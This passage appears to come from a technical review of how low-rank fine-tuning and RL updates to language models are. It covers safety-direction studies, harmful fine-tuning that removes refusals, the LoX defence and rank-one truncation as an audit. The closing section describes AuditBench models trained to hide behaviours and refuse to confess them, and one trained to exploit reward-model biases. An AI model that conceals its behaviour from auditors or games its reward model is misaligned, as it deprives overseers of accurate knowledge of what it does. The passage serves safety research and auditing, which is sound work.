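| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

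In the first four models, 15 of the 16 scores fell. Many of the drops are only about twice the reported uncertainty, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scores 78.3 on SafetyBench without any RL update. The full update changes this only to 77.4, while the enlarged top direction lowers it to 73.2. Ye and colleagues infer that the weaker directions preserve the model's knowledge and safety, but the knowledge seems to have been in the base weights already, and the enlarged direction seems to have done the damage. The weaker directions may normally offset the top direction's side effects, or the top direction may be harmless at its trained strength. Testing the top direction without enlargement would distinguish the two.

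For the same model, the ratio of truncated to fully trained scores overstates how much of the training gain the truncation preserves. On MMLU-Pro, the truncated model keeps 94% of the fully trained score but only 58% of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The Llama model is the counterexample. Truncation raised its SafetyBench score by 21 points and both knowledge scores by over six, though the model still lost three points on IF-Eval. Ye and colleagues note that this model went through SFT, then GRPO, then a second round of SFT on distilled answers, and suggest that truncation undid some of the forgetting that SFT had caused. The result also shows that enlarging a direction from an update with a lot of SFT doesn't always break the model, although it did in the experiments by Cai and colleagues.

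In another experiment, Ye and colleagues truncated the accumulated update to its top direction every ten steps of GRPO and continued training from there. Reward on training problems was clearly lower than in ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was nearly the same. They conclude that the other directions mostly overfit the training rewards. SafetyBench scores fell noticeably here too, so discarding those directions does some harm even if they add little to the trained task.

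### Heads and tails in preference tuning

Zhang and colleagues ran truncation tests without rescaling. They split each preference-tuning update into a head (its 16 strongest directions) and a tail (everything else). The head alone produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the tail alone left the model close to the base model.

Their LoRA adapters had a rank cap of 64, so the head takes up a quarter of the allowed directions and the tail has at most 48. The median entropy effective rank in the reference run finished at 42.0. This is under 5% of the maximum rank of most of the model's matrices, but the cap alone keeps it at or below 64. A better comparison is a random product of two LoRA factors, which would score about 63. The update is therefore moderately concentrated within its cap, but it can't show how many directions full fine-tuning would have used. The head may depend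 little on the preferences, since Altaf found almost the same stable rank after DPO with half of the labels swapped.

Comparing a head with a tail also mixes direction with size. The tail contains the smaller singular values, so it may have little effect simply because it is small. Rescaling either part to the other's norm would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

Zhang and colleagues also kept only the 16 strongest directions after every training step. The resulting models performed well below fully trained ones, especially on tasks unlike the training data. They conclude that the weaker directions help learning even though they do little by themselves. Another possible explanation is that this projection blocks new directions. A direction that first appears at step 100 must become stronger than the sixteenth-strongest existing one in a single step, or the projection deletes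 it. An ordinary rank-16 LoRA run would be a useful control because it doesn't delete new directions this way.

### One direction through time

The "rank-1 trajectories" in the title of the paper by Wei and colleagues concern a different matrix from the one Cai and colleagues measured, so the paper does not replicate their result. For each weight matrix, Wei and colleagues flatten the change $\Delta W$ at every checkpoint into one long row and stack the rows in order of training step. The rank of this stacked matrix measures how straight the path of training is. If the rank is one, each checkpoint's $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same fixed matrix, which may itself have full rank.

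This measure also needs a noise baseline. In one MLP matrix, the first direction held 81.4% of the variance among the top five. In a random walk, every step is independent noise. With many more weights than steps, the energies of the walk's directions are proportional to $1, \tfrac{1}{9}, \tfrac{1}{25}, \tfrac{1}{49}, \tfrac{1}{81}, \dots$, so the first holds 84% of the top five. The walk's progress along that direction is also nearly linear in time, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with over 0.98 for most of the real matrices.

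The spectrum is thus weak evidence that RL follows a simple path, and the predictions are better evidence. Wei and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first 75 steps, extended it to step 500, and got 71.6% on MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 71.5% after 500 steps of actual training. But extending the line too far can fail badly. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a line fitted to the first 50 steps gave 84.7% when extended to step 500 and 22.7% when extended to step 1,000.

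### One spectrum for both results

The same update can have nearly full rank by one test and need only one direction to pass the other. The table below shows this for a hypothetical 4,096 × 4,096 update made of one strong direction plus random noise. The middle column treats the top direction's share in the DAPO update as a share of the norm, and the last column uses the median energy share that Ji and colleagues measured.

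| | Pure noise | Top direction holds 3.7% of the energy | Top direction holds 18% of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, fp32 default | 99.94% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Threshold count, $t = 0.01$ | 98.7% | 92% | 81% |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 27 | 5.6 |
| Enlargement in a rank-one test | 32 times | 5.2 times | 2.4 times |

With the default cutoff, both concentrated updates have counts close to the 99.2–99.8% that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Real updates have several strong directions and a less regular tail, but the example shows that the two findings don't conflict.

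The RL updates in the released checkpoints measure as nearly full rank, but noise measures at least as high, and the count falls with a stricter cutoff or an allowance for rounding. The high count therefore doesn't show that RL needs all those directions. The claim that one direction is enough still holds when performance is measured as a share of the gain instead of a ratio of scores, at least for mathematics in the model that Ji and colleagues trained. However, it holds only if that direction is enlarged, and it doesn't extend to knowledge, instruction following or safety. The update itself isn't rank one by any energy-based measure, because the top direction typically holds well under half of the energy. The claim that only RL behaves this way has the least support, since the SFT and distillation updates used for comparison were about a thousand times larger or more.

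## The claim that safety training lies in a few directions

Several papers make a similar claim about safety, which in this literature mostly means refusing harmful requests. If a few directions in the weights made a model safe, developers could protect them during later fine-tuning, and attackers could look for them.

This idea combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a few directions are sufficient, so a model with only those directions of its safety training still behaves safely. The second is that those directions are specific to safety, so changing them leaves the model's other abilities alone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed that LoRA with a rank cap of one can teach refusals, which supports only the first claim. An experiment supporting the second has to measure ability as well as safety, and compare the chosen directions with others.

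### Weighting directions by the model's activations

Much of this work goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models. It ranks the directions of the whole weight matrix $W$, not of an update, and it weights them by the model's activations. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that $W$ receives while the model writes refusals. The method looks for the matrix $\widehat{W}$ of rank $k$ that changes the outputs least:

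$$\min_{\text{rank}(\widehat{W}) \le k} \|WX - \widehat{W}X\|_F^2$$

The Eckart–Young theorem applies to the product $WX$, so the solution is $\widehat{W} = U_k U_k^\top W$, where the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ output directions of $WX$.

If all inputs to the toy matrix with singular values 4 and 2 lie along $(1, -1)$, this ranking puts $(1, -1)$ first and gives no weight to $(1, 1)$, the strongest direction by energy.

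An activation-weighted rank therefore describes a matrix together with a set of prompts. One could also calculate it for an update, using $\Delta W X$, but the result could be far from the rank of $\Delta W$ because weighting by $X$ rescales the update unevenly. A layer's inputs tend to share some components, so the weighted spectrum will often look concentrated whatever the model learned.

Wei and colleagues excluded the directions that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They found that safety depended heavily on fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix, about 2.5%, while other abilities depended on those directions much less. They suggest that this sparsity may explain why later fine-tuning weakens safety so easily.

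Setting aside the shared directions was essential. Removing the single direction that ranked highest for safety lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks from 58% to 38%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the benchmarks have two answer options and three have four. The model evidently needed that direction for almost everything, not just safety.

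This evidence is behavioural and includes a non-safety comparison, so it does bear on specificity. However, Wei and colleagues did not include random directions among the rankings they compared, and multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's writing. They also found that protecting safety-relevant weights did little to preserve safety. Freezing nearly half of the model's weights made no difference once the model had trained on 50 ordinary instruction examples. Training can apparently make a model less safe without changing the weights on which its safety currently depends.

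If safety has a fixed place in the weights, different safety datasets should identify the same region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten datasets in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*. When they scored individual weights with the two methods Wei and colleagues used, the overlap between the ten resulting regions was 0.28 to 0.72. The overlap fell to 0.15 to 0.37 after they removed weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They conclude that current methods fail to find a stable safety region.

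The overlap is stricter than it sounds, because it divides the number of weights in all ten regions by the number in at least one. Suppose that 80% of each region is a core common to all ten, and that the other 20% is unique to that region. The overlap is then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.29 .$$

Even the lowest values are therefore consistent with a large common core, of up to 80% before the removal and 64% after it. Overlaps between pairs of regions would be easier to interpret. The experiment also covered individual weights, neurons, layers and LoRA weights but not activation-weighted directions, so the figure of 2.5% still needs to be tested this way.

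### How many directions of the update are enough

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with $\Delta W$ itself. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with DPO on HH-RLHF, then added only the top $k$ directions of each update to the base weights. Their "effective rank" is the smallest $k$ that brings the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model fulfils) to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. It was 6 for Llama-2-7B trained on 65,600 examples, and 3 for a Llama model trained on 22,500 examples and for two Mistral models.

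These numbers come from testing the model's behaviour, and no measure of the spectrum would have produced them. In the first Llama model, the top ten directions held about 15% of the update's energy and the top 500 held about 65%, so the 90% energy rank must lie between 500 and 2,000. The update is more concentrated than random noise, whose top ten directions held about 1%, but most of its energy lies outside the six directions that were enough for safety.

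This is better evidence of sufficiency than the rank-one tests on reinforcement learning, because the directions kept their trained strength. But the test used only 100 direct requests and no jailbreaks, and a model that fulfilled none of them could still fulfill up to about 3% of such requests in general. Perin and colleagues tried $k = 4$ and $k = 6$ but not 5, so the answer for the first model could be 5. A model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also pass, so a full test would measure the truncated model's usefulness too.

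In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that training on a single refusal can restore safety after harmful fine-tuning. It reduced the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 95.5% to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below the 12.1% it had before the harmful training.

They attribute this to the low rank of the "safety gradient", whose top 20 directions held 86% to 95% of its energy. But each token adds at most one to a gradient's rank, so a short exchange has a low-rank gradient whatever its subject. The natural control would be the gradient of an equally short answer about cooking, but they report no non-safety gradient in this comparison.

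Zhang and colleagues also put the intrinsic dimension of safety below 20. By "intrinsic dimension" they mean the number of gradient directions they kept in each matrix, not the number of trainable parameters. Their correction fixes the relative strength of those directions and adjusts only one overall coefficient, so their result is not comparable with an intrinsic dimension from training in a random subspace.

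### Strengthening the top directions

Perin and colleagues used their result to build a defence, also called LoX, which strengthens the top directions before anyone fine-tunes the model further:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\, U_k U_k^\top \Delta W$$

Here the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ output directions of $\Delta W$. With $\alpha = 1.25$, those directions have 2.25 times their trained strength. The table shows attack success rates for the Llama model with $k = 6$ after several kinds of later fine-tuning.

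| Later fine-tuning | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience, mean of three runs | 84% | 42% |

The model could still learn new tasks, and its accuracy on GSM8K was only 0.6 points lower than without LoX. The gains were less consistent for other models. For the Llama model with less safety training, LoX raised the attack success rate after obedience training from 69% to 81%. For the Mistral models, it lowered the rate after Alpaca training by only three points.

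The obedience rates also varied across the three LoX runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%. A smaller boost to the same six directions ($\alpha = 0.5$) gave a rate of 98%, which was worse than no defence.

Perin and colleagues compared LoX, which strengthens only the top directions, with strengthening the whole update, but the same $\alpha$ adds much more to the weights when it applies to every direction. A fairer comparison matches the size of the addition. Strengthening six directions by 1.25 adds at most 48% of the update's norm, and strengthening the whole update by 0.5 adds 50%. On the obedience test, these two gave 42% and 51%, a small difference given the spread between runs. Strengthening the top 100 directions by 1 adds 61% and gave 7%, a much clearer advantage. Selecting directions can therefore help, but strengthening a hundred worked better than strengthening six in this test.

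None of these comparisons includes random directions or the top directions of an update from non-safety training. A good control for the second case, based on Altaf's swapped-label experiment, would be to strengthen the top directions of an update from scrambled preferences and see whether that also protects the model.

LoX also lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any further training. Some of the model's refusals were just the word "No". Part of the protection may come from a general tendency to give short, negative answers. A test on harmless requests that sound dangerous would detect this.

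### Whether fine-tuning erases the safety directions

Perin and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the top directions of the alignment update. As evidence, they measured how much of the total weight change lies in those directions. In the model trained on 65,600 examples, the top ten directions accounted for 0.387 of the norm before training on GSM8K and 0.218 afterwards.

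That ratio would also fall if fine-tuning left the safety directions untouched and added a large change elsewhere. An unrelated update 1.5 times as large as the alignment update would reproduce the drop to 0.218 for the top ten directions. It would also give ratios of 0.36, 0.52 and 0.75 for the top 100, 500 and 2,000, close to the measured 0.37, 0.53 and 0.76. The ratios therefore suggest that the new update diluted the safety directions without cancelling them.

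Dilution alone doesn't explain why safety gets worse, since the old directions remain at full strength. Two papers examine curvature as a possible explanation, meaning how sharply the model's loss changes as its weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that alignment occupies a few sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning may avoid these directions at first, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then steers the weights into them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment flattens the curvature relative to the baseline, and that harmless fine-tuning concentrates it again in late MLP blocks.

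The two accounts differ on whether an aligned model starts out sharp or flat. Neither account can be inferred from the spectrum of $\Delta W$, because a model can be very sensitive to a direction that its safety training never changed. Low curvature rank and low update rank are therefore separate claims.

### Whether the directions are specific to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of specificity in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each aligned model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each new update in the top output directions of the earlier alignment update. As controls, they used the same number of directions, either drawn at random from the alignment update or taken from a random matrix.

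The top directions held about the same share of the new update's energy as random directions did, whether the new training was useful or harmful. But the two sets differed in their effect on behaviour. The table shows how much of each fine-tune's effect remained with a quarter of the directions, calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores. The effect is the rise in a harmfulness rating or in accuracy on GSM8K. The random directions come from the same alignment update.

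| Model | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 20% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 12% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 24% | 35% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

The top directions preserved more of the harmful training than random directions did in all five models, and more of the mathematics training in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions affect useful and harmful behaviour equally. There is good evidence that they affect both, because directions exclusive to safety would not have helped with mathematics. It is less certain that they affect both equally. On average, the top directions preserved 2.2 times as much of the harmful effect as random ones, but only 1.5 times as much of the mathematical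 effect. This difference could be noise, because full fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy by only 7 to 23 points, which makes the mathematics figures imprecise.

In a second experiment, they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the update that lay in the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and usefulness fell together. Removing the top directions reduced usefulness more than removing random ones did, while reducing harmfulness at a similar rate. This is a poor result for defences that filter updates this way. General knowledge scores stayed level and refusals of harmless requests stayed rare, so broader damage to the model doesn't explain the pattern.

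These experiments don't contradict the finding that six directions can be enough. A quarter of the directions in Llama 2 7B is about 1,000 per matrix. With only the top 1%, about 40 directions, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The experiments also tested how later training uses the alignment directions, whereas Perin and colleagues tested the alignment update itself.

In a third comparison, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the main output directions of the useful, harmful and alignment updates. They reasoned that if safety had its own subspace, the harmful and alignment updates would overlap most, but the useful and harmful updates did. This is weaker evidence than the first two comparisons because the useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update had a different starting point and recipe.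 Altaf found considerable overlap even between fine-tunes on unrelated data.

Overlap of output directions also doesn't account for the inputs. Two updates can write to the same output directions but respond to different prompts, such as harmful requests for one and mathematics problems for the other. The signed cosine that Altaf used would account for both inputs and outputs.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar comparison on activations. Harmful and useful prompts shared many of the main directions, and two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the useful set. These results don't establish their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable, because two groups of points can span the same subspace and still lie on opposite sides of a plane. In fact, when Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads,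 the classifiers for over half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that safety has a stable low-rank subspace separate from general ability. They start from the weight difference between a safe model and an unsafe copy, and keep the part that lies in the main activation-weighted output directions. Adding this part to a model can restore safety that later fine-tuning has weakened. For a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model fine-tuned to classify news, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 4% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. Adding the whole difference gave 51% refusals and 69% accuracy.

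For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same task, however, the whole difference did almost as well, with 99% refusals and no loss of accuracy. The selected part may also do less damage simply because it is smaller. Shrinking the whole difference to the same norm, as in Altaf's retest of Timber, would test this. The results show that part of a safety update can be enough to restore refusals with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that the directions serve only safety.

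The disagreement matters in practice because defences such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA rely on safety directions chosen in advance. *ASCENT* (2026) points out that such methods usually keep these directions fixed during fine-tuning, and proposes recalculating them as training proceeds. This would help if the directions move, but not if safety and usefulness share them.

### Rank-one truncation as an audit

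Auditors have a fine-tuned model that may hide something, and they want to know what its training put there. AuditBench is a collection of 56 such models, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Each model acquired its behaviour through LoRA fine-tuning and was then trained not to confess it. Many of the updates have stable ranks between 1 and 2, which suggested a simple audit in which the auditor keeps only the top direction of each matrix's update and asks the model about itself.

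In a trial of this method, each truncated model answered 15 general questions that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. The lower range was close to the results of the benchmark's existing methods.

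One explanation is that the top direction contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confessing. The spectrum alone isn't enough to confirm this. The models may also have differed before truncation, since even before the training against confessing, those that had learned from documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the others.

Truncation could also work just by weakening the whole update, if the concealment is more fragile than the behaviour it conceals. The trial had no control for this, such as a uniformly smaller update, the second direction alone or a random direction of equal size. Since the hidden behaviour and the concealment were trained in separate stages, one could decompose each stage's update and check which one the top direction resembles.

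The method is less promising when a model has learned several things. In a model trained to exploit 52 biases in its reward model, the top direction alone revealed none of them. The top two directions revealed three biases, and so did the top three, but only the top three also led GPT-5 to suggest that reward models might be involved. All of these updates came from LoRA, so these results don't show whether one direction would reveal as much after full fine-tuning.
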